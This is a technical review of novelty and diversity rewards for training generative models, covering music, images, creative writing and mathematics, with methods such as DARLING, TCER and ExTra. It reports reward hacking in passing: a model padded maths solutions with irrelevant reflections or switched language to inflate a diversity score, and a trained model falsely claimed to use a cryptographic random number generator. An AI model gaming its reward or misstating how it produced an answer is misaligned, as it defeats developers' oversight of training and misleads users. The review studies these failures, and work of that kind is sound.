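Measuring surprise with a separate audience model distinguishes deliberate surprise from indecision. Suppose the composer model gives a strange chord a probability of 0.9 and the audience model gives it 0.02. The chord's surprisal is then 0.1 nats for the composer and 3.9 for the audience. If the composer instead picks evenly among 50 chords, every choice has a surprisal of 3.9 nats for the composer, even though none is planned. A reward based on the composer's own surprisal would be higher for the random choice. But random notes can also have high surprisal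 under an audience model that predicts tunes, so the reward still needs a test of value.

*DeepCreativity* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2022) describes two ways to score a piece with an audience network. The first is one minus the probability of the piece's least expected note. The second is the number of notes whose probability falls below a threshold. If one note in a 100-note tune has a probability of 0.001, the first score is 0.999, and replacing the other notes with random ones could raise it by at most 0.001. The first score therefore gives little incentive to write noise, although it rewards a wrong note as much as an equally improbable inspired one. The second score rewards noise much more, since most of the random notes could fall below the threshold.

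They also describe a measure that compares an event's probability with that of the most likely alternative. If a listener considers ten notes equally likely, each has a surprisal of 2.3, but none is really surprising. Under this measure, white noise would stop being surprising once the listener had learned to expect it.

Some evidence suggests that audience models can stand in for people. *Estimating Musical Surprisal in Audio* (2025) reports earlier findings that surprisal from a suitable model correlates with how surprising listeners find music and with the music's complexity. This supports using surprisal to measure surprise, but not quality or novelty. A strange chord can surprise listeners in an otherwise familiar piece, and *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) notes that a very novel piece may contain few surprises if it is internally consistent. Rewarding surprisal note by note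 could therefore produce familiar songs with odd chords more readily than a new kind of music.

### Rewarding variety across images

A generator can also earn its reward for the variety of everything it makes. Farnia, Goli and Gohari (2026), in *Imaginative Generative AI*, represent each image by an embedding and measure how evenly the images spread over independent directions in the embedding space. If they spread evenly over ten directions, the measure, called *von Neumann entropy*, is log 10. The generator minimises

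$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\lambda H(\pi)$$

where H is the entropy and λ its weight. Farnia and colleagues call the entropy of the real data the "Entropy Wall". Below it, a larger λ can restore variety that the model lost in training. To get above it, the generator has to depart from the data.

A slightly smoothed version of H rewards each image according to how rarely the generator uses that image's embedding directions, so repeating one strange image makes it less rewarding. With embeddings of d numbers and a smoothing setting ε, the reward can't exceed (1 − ε) log(d/ε), which is 11.1 if d is 768 and ε is 0.01. At λ = 0.5, no image can become more than about 260 times as likely as it was in the original model. If worthless images made up 0.01 per cent of the original model's output, they could make up at most 2.6 per cent at the optimum. At λ = 1 the limit is nearly 69,000 times,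 which is too high to restrict their share.

In practice, Farnia and colleagues approximate the optimum by steering a diffusion model during generation, without retraining it. They report more varied images, judged both by the embedding that guided the model and by separate measures of quality and diversity. Those measures depend on which differences an embedding captures, so they don't show whether people would find the images more imaginative.

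*Novelty Nets*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, proposes to steer each new image away from all the previous ones. An image is new only once, so a model that never changes can't keep track of novelty. Gwern would add a small network that learns, after every finished image, to recognise what the model has already made. While the next image is being generated, the network estimates the probability that it is a repeat, and the generator adjusts the image slightly to lower that probability. A company could run one such network for all its users, so that images would also differ from user to user.

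Nobody has tested the proposal in the essay, and one detail could defeat its purpose. A network that sees only old images might learn to classify every image as old. If that happens, Gwern suggests training it on slightly altered copies as examples of new images. But this would teach the network that a small alteration makes an image new, and the generator could then produce near-copies that the network classifies as new. Unrelated images would be safer examples. The steering would also have to stay weak, because only the generator's ordinary training keeps the image looking like something a person might want.

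## Creative writing: three ways to combine difference with quality

No program can check whether a short story is good, so a developer who wants to reward unusual stories has to use a less certain measure of quality. DARLING measures quality with a reward model trained on people's preferences, and measures difference by comparing a generator's answers with one another. TCER bases its measure of quality on a collection of good writing, and compares a model's probabilities before and after training on that collection. A method based on associative thinking uses a language model to grade each text for both quality and difference.

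### Sorting answers by meaning

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARLING, short for diversity-aware reinforcement learning. The generator writes eight answers to each request, and a classifier labels every pair of answers as the same or different in meaning. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the three other jokes, so each scores 2/3, while the remaining jokes score 1.

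The classifier is a small network trained on human judgements of 1,000 pairs of answers. On another 100 pairs, it matched the human judgement 78 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse on the same task.

The reward for an answer is its quality, as scored by the reward model, multiplied by its diversity:

$$R_i=r(y_i)\times\text{Div}(y_i)$$

This rewards diversity rather than novelty, so eight different clichés about rain get the full diversity score. A strange poem loses its bonus once the generator starts repeating it.

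### Multiplying and adding

Suppose the generator has nearly collapsed and writes the same window poem seven times, along with one string of random letters. The reward model gives the poem 8 and the letters 0. Each copy of the poem differs from one of the seven other answers, so its diversity is 1/7, while the letters differ from all seven and have a diversity of 1. Multiplying reward by diversity gives each copy 1.14 and the letters 0, so training still favours the poem.

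Before adding the two scores, a developer has to put them on the same scale, for example by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread. The poems then get +0.38 for quality and −0.38 for diversity, and the letters get −2.65 and +2.65. All eight totals are zero, so the answers give the generator no training signal, even though one of them is gibberish.

Multiplying is still weaker than a value gate. If the reward model scored the letters 2 instead of 0, they would earn 2 against each window poem's 1.14, and training would make them more likely. The product also depends on the zero point of the reward model's scale. A reward model learns only which of two answers people prefer, so adding 10 to all its scores would not change how it ranks them. But the letters would then earn 10 and each window poem 2.57. Multiplying therefore protects against noise only if worthless answers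 score close to zero or below it, and nothing in the training of a reward model guarantees that they will.

When all eight poems in a group are identical, each gets a reward of zero and therefore an advantage of zero. DARLING can slow mode collapse, and can reverse it while some variety is left, but it cannot restore variety to a generator that has collapsed completely.

### DARLING's results

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests people had sent to chatbots, and tested them on five benchmarks. AlpacaEval and the two versions of Arena-Hard measure how often GPT-4o prefers the model's answers to a fixed set of other answers. The Arena-Hard results here cover only its creative-writing requests. EQ-Bench uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate 32 pieces of creative writing on the Elo scale used in chess. NoveltyBench counts how many answers to a request differ in meaning. "Rarity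 bonus" in the table is an earlier method that gives higher rewards to answers the model was unlikely to write.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | Arena-Hard 1.0 | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, none | 31.9% | 7.1% | 30.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 45.5% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Rarity bonus | 45.6% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 724 | 3.53 |
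| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70 billion parameters, none | 44.6% | 17.7% | 64.9% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Quality only | 73.3% | 89.7% | 79.2% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| Rarity bonus | 69.5% | 84.2% | 76.4% | 1,346 | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 85.7% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

Training for quality alone removed more than half of the smaller model's variety. DARLING kept that variety at about its original level, increased the larger model's, and scored highest on every measure of quality. These are the strongest results of any method in this section, but the evaluation used no human readers. The classifier behind the NoveltyBench count was also trained on mostly the same human annotations as the classifier in DARLING's reward, so the count partly measures how well the generator learned to maximize that reward.

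The sample answers suggest that some of the gain may come from padding. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the original 70-billion-parameter model answered 53 all four times. The DARLING version answered 53, 73, 67 and 53, and in three of the four answers it claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a language model that simply writes its answer does not have. When asked for one place to buy a wallet, with no explanation, the original model answered Amazon every time. The DARLING version named three different shops across four answers and added several lines of reasons to each. Li and colleagues count the differing reasons as meaningful variety. A classifier could easily do the same, so training may reward the generator for attaching a new justification, true or not, to an old answer.

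They also ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time, on the smaller model.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only, without dividing by the group's spread | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality plus difference in meaning | 53.2% | 69.2% | 5.23 |
| Quality times difference in meaning (DARLING) | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
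| DARLING with division by the group's spread | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality times difference in wording | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |

Adding difference and quality worked almost as well as multiplying them. Li and colleagues chose multiplication mainly because it doesn't require adjusting scales or weights. The experiment is a weak test of whether either rule protects against noise. The generator started as a competent chatbot and a KL penalty kept it near its starting point, so it probably wrote little gibberish for either rule to reward.

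Much of DARLING's improvement in quality comes from leaving out GRPO's division by the spread of each group's scores, a change separate from its diversity score. That change alone accounts for 3.8 of the 6.4 points that DARLING gains over the quality-only reward on AlpacaEval, and 7.0 of the 7.7 on Arena-Hard. It barely affects the number of distinct answers by itself, so the gain in variety comes from the diversity score. But the score's effect also depends on the change, because restoring the division cuts DARLING's distinct answers from 5.49 to 3.35.

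### Rewarding different words

The wording-based reward in the last row drops the classifier and measures an answer's diversity as the share of its four-word sequences that appear in none of the other answers. A generator can therefore score well by expressing the same idea in different words. The judges liked the results as much as DARLING's, and perhaps slightly more, but the answers differed less in meaning.

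On mathematics problems, this reward also led to clear reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Li and colleagues found the model switching to another language or adding reflections after it had finished its solution. In one example, the model solves a geometry problem correctly and then describes what it found difficult, what it learned and how hard it would rate the question. These irrelevant sentences raise the diversity score because they are unlikely to match anything in the other solutions, and they don't lower the quality reward because it depends only on the final answer.

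DARLING itself did better on mathematics. Li and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict whether Llama 3.3 would classify two solutions as using different strategies. It matched Llama's classification 89 per cent of the time. They then trained two Qwen3 base models without a KL penalty, giving correct answers a quality of 1 and wrong answers 0. The table averages results on four sets of competition problems, three of which contain only 30 problems each.

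| Model and reward | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| 4 billion parameters, DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |
| 14 billion parameters, correctness only | 32.2% | 60.0% |
| 14 billion parameters, DARLING | 36.1% | 70.2% |

The larger gain over many attempts fits the idea that the models learned a wider range of methods, but it may also come partly from the extra weight DARLING gives to problems the model rarely solves. The diversity score compares a correct solution with wrong ones too, so a single correct solution among seven different failures earns 1, while seven correct solutions by the same method earn 1/7 each if the eighth answer is different. The experiments do not separate the effect of this weighting from the benefit of variety.

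### Confidence makes writing trivial

In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) wanted to train writing models without paying for a judge. They took a general-purpose language model, the *generalist*, and fine-tuned a copy of it on good writing to produce a *specialist*. They kept both models frozen and used them to train a third, the generator.

The simplest reward is the specialist's confidence, the logarithm of the probability it gives to each token the generator writes. This is surprisal with its sign reversed. Without other restraints, the generator maximizes this reward by always choosing the specialist's most likely token, so a poem about rain ends up with the specialist's most predictable phrases. Wang and colleagues call this "Triviality Bias". In their experiments, the confidence reward still raised most scores above the fine-tuned model's, but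 the generator's entropy fell steadily and some of its texts became wordier and more repetitive.

Their remedy adds the log ratio between the specialist's probability and the generalist's, which is high for tokens that training on good writing made more likely. If π is the generator, π_s the specialist and π_b the generalist, the average of this ratio is a difference between two KL divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_s(y)}{\pi_b(y)}\right]=D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_s)$$

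The reward rises as the generator's writing moves away from ordinary text and falls as it moves away from good writing. It subtracts one distance from the other, whereas Chemla–Romeu-Santos and Esling's proposal for music divides two such distances. Subtraction is less safe against noise. If gibberish has a distance of 1,000 from the generalist and 950 from the specialist, it scores 50, while a good story with distances of 20 and 2 scores only 18.

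The log ratio also carries information about value. At the optimum of training with a KL penalty, the log ratio between the trained model and the original equals the reward, up to a scale and a constant. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) extends this result to other f-divergences. So if we treat the specialist as the result of such training, the log ratio recovers the preferences implicit in the collection of good writing. Because both models are frozen, a token's ratio does not rise when the generator uses that token more. This removes the feedback that makes it dangerous to reward a generator for its distance from a copy of itself.

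### How TCER corrects the reward

The full reward for a token t, with the settings Wang and colleagues used, is

$$R(t)=\log\pi_s(t)+3\,\big(1-\pi_s(t)\big)^2\log\frac{\pi_s(t)}{\pi_b(t)}$$

The squared factor shrinks the log ratio towards zero when the specialist is already confident. The invented tokens in the table show why this matters.

| Token | Specialist's probability | Generalist's probability | Confidence alone | With the log ratio but no squared factor | TCER |
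|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase learned from the good writing | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.11 | 6.49 | −0.04 |
| Striking word the specialist favours | 0.2 | 0.02 | −1.61 | 5.30 | 2.81 |
| Unusual word neither model favours | 0.02 | 0.02 | −3.91 | −3.91 | −3.91 |
| Random characters | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | −13.8 | −13.8 | −13.8 |

Confidence alone gives the stock phrase the highest score. Adding the log ratio without the squared factor barely reduces the phrase's lead over the striking word, because fine-tuning raised the probability that the specialist assigns to the stock phrase. TCER ranks the striking word first and still scores the random characters far lower, because it keeps the confidence term.

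The formula can also reward errors when probabilities are very small. Suppose the specialist gives a typing error a probability of one in 10,000 and the generalist gives it one in 10 million. The ratio is 1,000, and the typing error would earn 11.5 points, more than any token in the table. Wang and colleagues therefore add 0.00001 to both probabilities inside the logarithm, which lowers the typing error's reward to about −2.

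A text's reward is the average over its tokens, so a text doesn't score higher just for being longer. Each group contains the generator's eight attempts and a text from the collection of good writing. If that text scores well, it raises the group's average, and a bland attempt is more likely to fall below that average. TCER doesn't use a judge, but it depends on someone having chosen good examples.

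### TCER's results

The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on the DeepWriting collection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the long texts and the tasks in literature and arts, and GPT-4o judged the story continuations and similar tasks.

| Version of the model | Long texts | Story continuation and similar tasks | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
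| Original | 74.7 | 76.3 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuned on good writing | 83.1 | 85.8 | 63.1 |
| Then rewarded for confidence | 84.5 | 84.7 | 64.6 |
| Then rewarded with TCER | 86.3 | 86.4 | 67.8 |
| TCER without the squared factor | 81.5 | 79.1 | 62.7 |
| TCER without the confidence term | 76.2 | 72.0 | 60.1 |

Without the confidence term, the reward measures only the divergence between two models and does not directly favor likely text. The generator trained on this reward scored worse on all nine writing measures than it had before reinforcement learning, and worse than the original model on story continuation. Wang and colleagues call this a catastrophic collapse. They do not show what the generator wrote, but its literature score was still above the original model's, so it probably was not producing random tokens.

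TCER usually scored one to three points higher than plain confidence. But when Wang and colleagues applied both rewards to another model already trained for writing, confidence scored slightly higher on story continuation and on writing for education. In literature and arts, however, confidence lowered that model's score from 70.6 to 69.6, while TCER raised it to 74.2. TCER also helped on mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 44.1 per cent on six tests after fine-tuning, 48.9 with confidence and 50.2 with TCER.

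Wang and colleagues also tested whether good sentences receive higher rewards. Three language models acted as judges and picked the best sentences in 10,000 texts. Selecting the same number of sentences from each text by confidence matched 20.7 per cent of the judges' choices, while selecting by TCER matched 35.8 per cent. TCER did clearly better but still missed almost two-thirds. In one story about a tactless superhero, its highest-scoring sentence was "The rest of us have feelings too, you know", which the judges had not chosen. TCER did give a blank line in the same story a low score of −29.5, compared with −9.1 for confidence.

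The evidence that TCER prevents repetition is weaker. Entropy fell more slowly than under the confidence reward, but Wang and colleagues did not count how many different stories the generator could write. Their proof that varied text must receive a higher reward than predictable text assumes that the log ratio is always positive, but the ratio is negative for any token to which the specialist assigns a lower probability than the generalist does. The proof also leaves out the confidence that varied text loses. The squared factor raises the reward for variety but does not guarantee it.

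### Asking a judge to count associations

*Training Emergent Joint Associations* (Singh, Singha et al., 2025) bases its reward on the idea that creative people connect things others keep apart. It treats each connection in a text as a separate small idea. For example, a poem that compares rain to a tax inspector contains one association, and arguably a second if the inspector then audits the gutters.

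Language models grade every text with checklists for four qualities adapted from the psychologist J. P. Guilford's work on divergent thinking:

- novelty, for which the grader looks for rare or unusual combinations of concepts
- fluency, for which it counts distinct associations
- flexibility, for which it sorts the associations into categories and scores their range
- elaboration, for which it assesses how fully the text develops them.

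The four grades combine into one reward. Human participants annotated 50 samples, and Singh and colleagues adjusted the checklists until the grades agreed with the human annotations. The paper does not include the checklists or the weights, so other researchers cannot test the graders directly.

They trained the models for 100 rounds with 32 outputs each, and stopped early to avoid damaging the models' fluency. A language model judged the stories and charts, and ordinary test cases checked the code. The table gives the improvement over the same model before training.

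| Task | DeepSeek-distill-7B | Phi-4-13B | Phi-3.5-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 12.1% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Code | 8.3% | 7.2% | −1.5% |
| Charts | 9.5% | 10.2% | 8.7% |

A second table in the paper gives slightly different figures, such as 6.3 instead of 7.2 per cent for Phi-4 on code. The code results are the most informative because a program either passes its tests or fails them, so a grader's preference for elaborate connections cannot raise the score. The gains for two models are therefore surprising. But Singh and colleagues compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Training for the same number of rounds on an ordinary quality reward might have improved the models just as much, so we cannot conclude from the experiment that associations were responsible.

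For stories, Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.78 between the reward and people's ratings of creativity. This supports using the graders to rank typical stories. It is weaker evidence that the graders can rank stories written to score highly, which reinforcement learning trains a generator to produce.

A generator could probably exploit all four checklists at once by listing comparisons. For example, a poem could compare rain to a tax inspector, a violin, a legal appeal and a bowl of soup, with a sentence explaining each. It would contain many unusual associations from several categories and develop them all, even if the poem were bad. Longer texts have room for more associations, and impressive vocabulary might pass for novelty. Fluent nonsense could also score well, although random letters should score badly because they connect nothing. The graders also appear to assess each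 text separately. If so, a generator that kept writing the same poem would earn the full reward each time.

Singh and colleagues report occasional losses of fluency and factual accuracy, mainly in code, but no reward hacking as such. They also warn that the argument may be circular when language models supply both the reward and the test. *RLMR* (2025) shows how such a reward can damage abilities it does not measure. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a writing reward model alone raised its writing score from 6.14 to 6.35 but lowered its score on a test of complex instructions from 74.8 to 68.4 per cent.

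### Choosing unusual examples to learn from

Preference optimization can combine difference with quality more simply, by changing which examples the model learns from. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to each request and train the model to prefer the most unusual high-scoring answer to the most typical low-scoring one. With a threshold that counted answers in the top 30 per cent of the score range as good, lists of keywords for stories were 74.6 per cent more diverse than after standard training, but 6.4 per cent lower in quality. Loosening the threshold increased variety and lowered quality further. The threshold is relative to the other answers, so an unusual bad answer can pass if they are all bad.

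Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, used stories posted on Reddit, with readers' votes as the measure of quality. In each training pair, the higher-voted story counts for more if it differs from the others written for the same prompt. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, this made texts 23 per cent more diverse and lowered quality scores by 5 per cent. Because people wrote all the training examples, the rare texts the model learned to favour were unlikely to be gibberish. Chung and colleagues found that quality fell when there were too few stories per prompt, but that better examples or a small change to the formula fixed this.

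### Protection against noise and repetition

TCER has the best protection against noise, because a token that both models give a low probability loses points however unusual it is. The ablation supports this, since removing the confidence term undid much of what fine-tuning had achieved. DARLING relies on its reward model to give bad writing low scores, and its success on four tests of quality suggests that this was enough for a generator that started out competent. Nobody has reported what happens to DARLING when the reward model scores gibberish too highly, which is where multiplying quality by difference could go wrong.

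DARLING is the only one of the three designs that directly discourages repetition. It is also the only one with a count of distinct answers, which was 5.49, compared with 2.08 for training on quality alone. TCER slows the loss of entropy, and the associative reward provides no obvious protection against repetition. Even DARLING's count may miss similarities that matter in fiction. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories still converged on similar emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve diversity. A classifier that compares what two stories are about could easily label them as different even if both begin with the weather and end in reconciliation.

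Human readers have judged the output of few of these methods. Chung and colleagues tested theirs with human readers, as did *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026), which used no novelty reward. It trained a model by imitation to switch into a looser style, closer to a base model's, for parts of a text. People rated the results as more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3 per cent of cases. DARLING and TCER have not yet had a comparable test, so a developer choosing between these methods has much more evidence from language models' ratings of the stories than from readers' ratings.

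## Mathematics: rewarding rare answers only when they are correct

A program cannot reliably judge a short story, but it can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, can check every step of a proof. Random characters fail both tests, so if a developer gives a novelty bonus only for correct answers, noise gets no bonus. Telling a new method from a reworded old one is still difficult.

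### Counting several attempts

Researchers often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another has a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The first model's pass@1 and pass@16 are both 50 per cent. The second model's pass@1 is 30 per cent, but its pass@16 is 99.7 per cent. A high pass@16 is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt, as Lean can for proofs. A person with a new problem and no answer key cannot do this.

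Ordinary reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a theorem-proving model on about 9,600 Lean problems. With up to 16 attempts per problem, the trained model found clearly more proofs than the original. With the largest numbers of attempts, up to 512, it found fewer.

This seems to be because training rarely strengthened unusual proofs. When He and colleagues compared the model before and after training, the most likely correct proofs had usually become more probable, but the least likely almost never had. Yet unlikely proofs matter most when a model gets many attempts. If the chance of solving a problem rises by a fifth, from 1 in 512 to 1.2 in 512, pass@512 rises from 63 to 70 per cent. The same proportional increase on a problem the model already solves half the time leaves pass@512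 at practically 100 per cent.

### ExTra's memory of earlier solutions

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, pay a bonus for correct solutions that differ from earlier ones. A small separate model turns each solution y into an embedding e(y). The memory M holds the embeddings of the six most recent correct solutions to the same problem, together with the other correct solutions in the current group. The bonus is

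$$b(y)=\begin{cases}1-\max_{z\in M}\cos\big(e(y),z\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. A correct solution with a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest neighbour in the memory earns 0.1, and one with a similarity of 0.5 earns 0.5. Because only the nearest neighbour counts, a copy of any solution in the memory earns nothing, however different the others are. The memory is short, so a method can count as novel again once six other solutions have pushed it out. The bonus rewards a model for rotating among methods it already uses as well as for finding new ones.

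ExTra's second part, *regeneration*, restarts unsolved problems from a promising partial solution. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems. The bonus weight is 1 unless the row lists another.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Regeneration only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
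| Both (ExTra) | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| Both, bonus weight 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| Both, bonus weight 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |
| Both, novelty from four-token sequences | 51.0% | 68.2% |
| Both, novelty from the model's own surprise | 49.4% | 67.9% |

The bonus alone accounts for most of the gain. ExTra's largest improvement was 20 points of pass@16 on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, but that is only six of the set's 30 problems. On another small model, Nemotron-1.5B, ExTra raised average pass@1 only from 57.9 to 58.9 per cent and pass@16 from 77.2 to 79.8.

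With a weight of 5, the model did worse than with plain GRPO, even though wrong answers still earned no bonus. So restricting the bonus to correct answers keeps out noise but does not make a large bonus safe. One likely reason is that the bonus shifts training towards easy problems. Six correct solutions to the same problem normally produce no update. At a weight of 5, a bonus of 0.15 gives each of them an advantage of 0.75, about what a correct answer gets in a group where a third of the answers are wrong.

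### Before or after normalisation

ExTra adds its bonus, with weight γ, after GRPO has normalised the group's rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}+\gamma\,b(y_i)$$

The table shows two invented groups of six answers and the advantages that result from adding the same bonus at each point, with γ = 1.

| Answers | Bonus | No bonus | Added before | Added after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
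| **All six correct** | | | | |
| Five familiar solutions | 0.10 | 0 | −0.45 | +0.10 |
| One slightly different solution | 0.15 | 0 | +2.24 | +0.15 |
| **Four correct, two wrong** | | | | |
| Three familiar solutions | 0.10 | +0.71 | +0.51 | +0.81 |
| One unusual solution | 0.50 | +0.71 | +1.20 | +1.21 |
| Two wrong answers | 0 | −1.41 | −1.37 | −1.41 |

When all six answers are correct, adding the bonus early turns a difference of 0.05 into a gap of 2.7 and trains the model away from five correct solutions, even though the sixth may differ only in its phrasing. Adding the bonus afterwards keeps the gap at 0.05. In the mixed group, the distortion is milder because most of the spread comes from the difference between right and wrong answers.

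Hu, Jia and colleagues defend their choice with algebra of this kind, not a training comparison. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did apply diversity early, dividing each reward by one plus the answer's total similarity to the rest of its group. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model still averaged 56.7 per cent pass@1 on five benchmarks, compared with 54.8 per cent for GRPO. But two extra AIME problems account for 1.3 of those 1.9 points, and pass@1 does not measure whether the model learned more methods.

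A developer could also keep the early bonus and leave out the division by the spread. In the all-correct group, the advantages would then be −0.008 and +0.042, so the gap between them would be as small as before. Chen and colleagues also tried their reward with a variant of GRPO that omits the division, and accuracy rose from 56.0 to 58.2 per cent.

### Other definitions of a rare answer

ExTra calls a solution rare if its embedding is far from those of earlier solutions. He and colleagues use probability instead. They rank the G answers in a group by how likely the generator was to write them, with rank 0 for the likeliest, and set

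$$R_i=\begin{cases}1-0.25\,\dfrac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G} & \text{if the proof is correct}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A correct proof earns 0.75 if it is the most likely and almost 1 if it is at the bottom of the ranking. Because the reward depends on rank, a proof with a probability of one in a trillion earns no more than one that is only slightly less likely than the others. This avoids the enormous ratios that make chi-squared rewards unstable.

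With the new reward, rare correct proofs became likelier than common ones to gain probability, reversing the pattern that He and colleagues had found. The reward improved pass@k for large k but slightly lowered pass@1. Over one pass through the 9,600 training problems, the original model solved 7,707 and ordinary GRPO solved 7,860. Adding the new reward, a stronger KL penalty and a second optimization step per batch raised the total to 8,065. The same version without the new reward solved 8,008, so most of the improvement came from the KL penalty and the extra step. The extra step helps because GRPO limits how far each answer's probability can move, and once the likely proofs reach that limit, later steps act mainly on the unlikely ones.

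Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, define rarity by method. For each problem, a larger language model reads all eight solutions and groups those that use the same overall strategy. If $f_i$ solutions share answer i's strategy, its advantage becomes

$$A_i=\frac{1}{f_i^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where α lies between 0 and 1. The weight also applies to wrong answers, so a failed attempt at a rare method keeps its full penalty, while failures by a common method share theirs. A rare method that succeeds less often than the group's average therefore still loses ground.

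On AIME problems, the average of pass@k for k from 1 to 64 was 0.131 for the original Qwen2.5-7B, 0.116 after GRPO and 0.160 with the new weights. Gains over GRPO on physics and medical questions were much smaller, at 0.008 and 0.004. On a hard general mathematics test, with k up to 256, the method scored 0.291, the same as the original model.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, count final outcomes. Their method, IPS-GRPO, divides each reward by the share $\hat p$ of the group that reached the same outcome o:

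$$\tilde R(o)=\frac{R(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\,\varepsilon)}$$

The constant ε limits the bonus for very rare outcomes. In an idealised model of training, each outcome's probability settles in proportion to its reward, so equally good outcomes become equally common. Worthless outcomes must earn exactly zero, because there are so many gibberish strings that even a tiny reward for each would shift almost all the probability to them.

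Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning tasks with many valid answers and a complete list of them. It found 43.9 per cent of the valid answers in causal inference, compared with 16.0 per cent for ordinary GRPO. The figures were 90.0 and 31.6 per cent in reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and 60.7 and 9.5 per cent in a task on Boolean rules. These are the largest gains in variety of any method here, but the causal inference figure is the best of 15 combinations of group size and ε, whose results ranged from 17.6 to 43.9 per cent with no clear pattern.

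The method would have no effect on most school mathematics problems, because they have only one right answer. All correct solutions reach the same outcome, so dividing by its share multiplies their rewards by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation then removes. To reward different ways of solving a problem, a developer would again need a judge to tell them apart.

The next table compares the advantages in an invented group of eight answers. Five are correct and use a common method, one is correct and uses a rare method, and two are wrong. The calculation assumes that the ExTra bonuses are 0.1 and 0.5, α = 1, ε imposes no limit, and the rare solution is the least likely. It treats each method as a separate outcome for IPS-GRPO and gives each wrong answer its own strategy.

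| Reward | Common method, correct | Rare method, correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| ExTra | +0.68 | +1.08 | −1.73 |
| Rank by probability | +0.33 to +0.67 | +0.92 | −1.71 |
| Weight by strategy | +0.12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Inverse frequency | −0.17 | +2.54 | −0.85 |

Only inverse frequency trains the model away from a correct answer in this group, because it lowers the probability of any outcome that makes up more than an equal share of the correct answers. When every answer in a group is correct, He and colleagues skip the group, and the strategy weight multiplies an advantage of zero, so neither method preserves variety on problems that the model always solves. ExTra and IPS-GRPO still distinguish between solutions in these groups.

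### What a diversity kernel guarantees

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning–Creativity Trade-off*, study what such rewards do to the whole distribution of solutions. Their framework, Distributional Creative Reasoning (DCR), uses a *kernel* k(y, y′), a function that scores how similar two solutions are. With a and b as weights, the generator maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V]+a\,H(\pi)-b\,Q(\pi)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad Q(\pi)=\sum_{y,y'}k(y,y')\,\pi(y)\,\pi(y')$$

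H is the entropy, and Q is the average similarity of two independent outputs. Suppose a problem has four correct solutions, three that use the quadratic formula in different words and one that uses factoring. Entropy is highest when all four are equally common, so 75 per cent of the solutions use the quadratic formula. If the kernel scores rewordings as 1 and different methods as 0, Q is lowest when each method accounts for half of the solutions. In the recommended version, Q counts only pairs of correct solutions, so the kernel does not reward different ways of being wrong.

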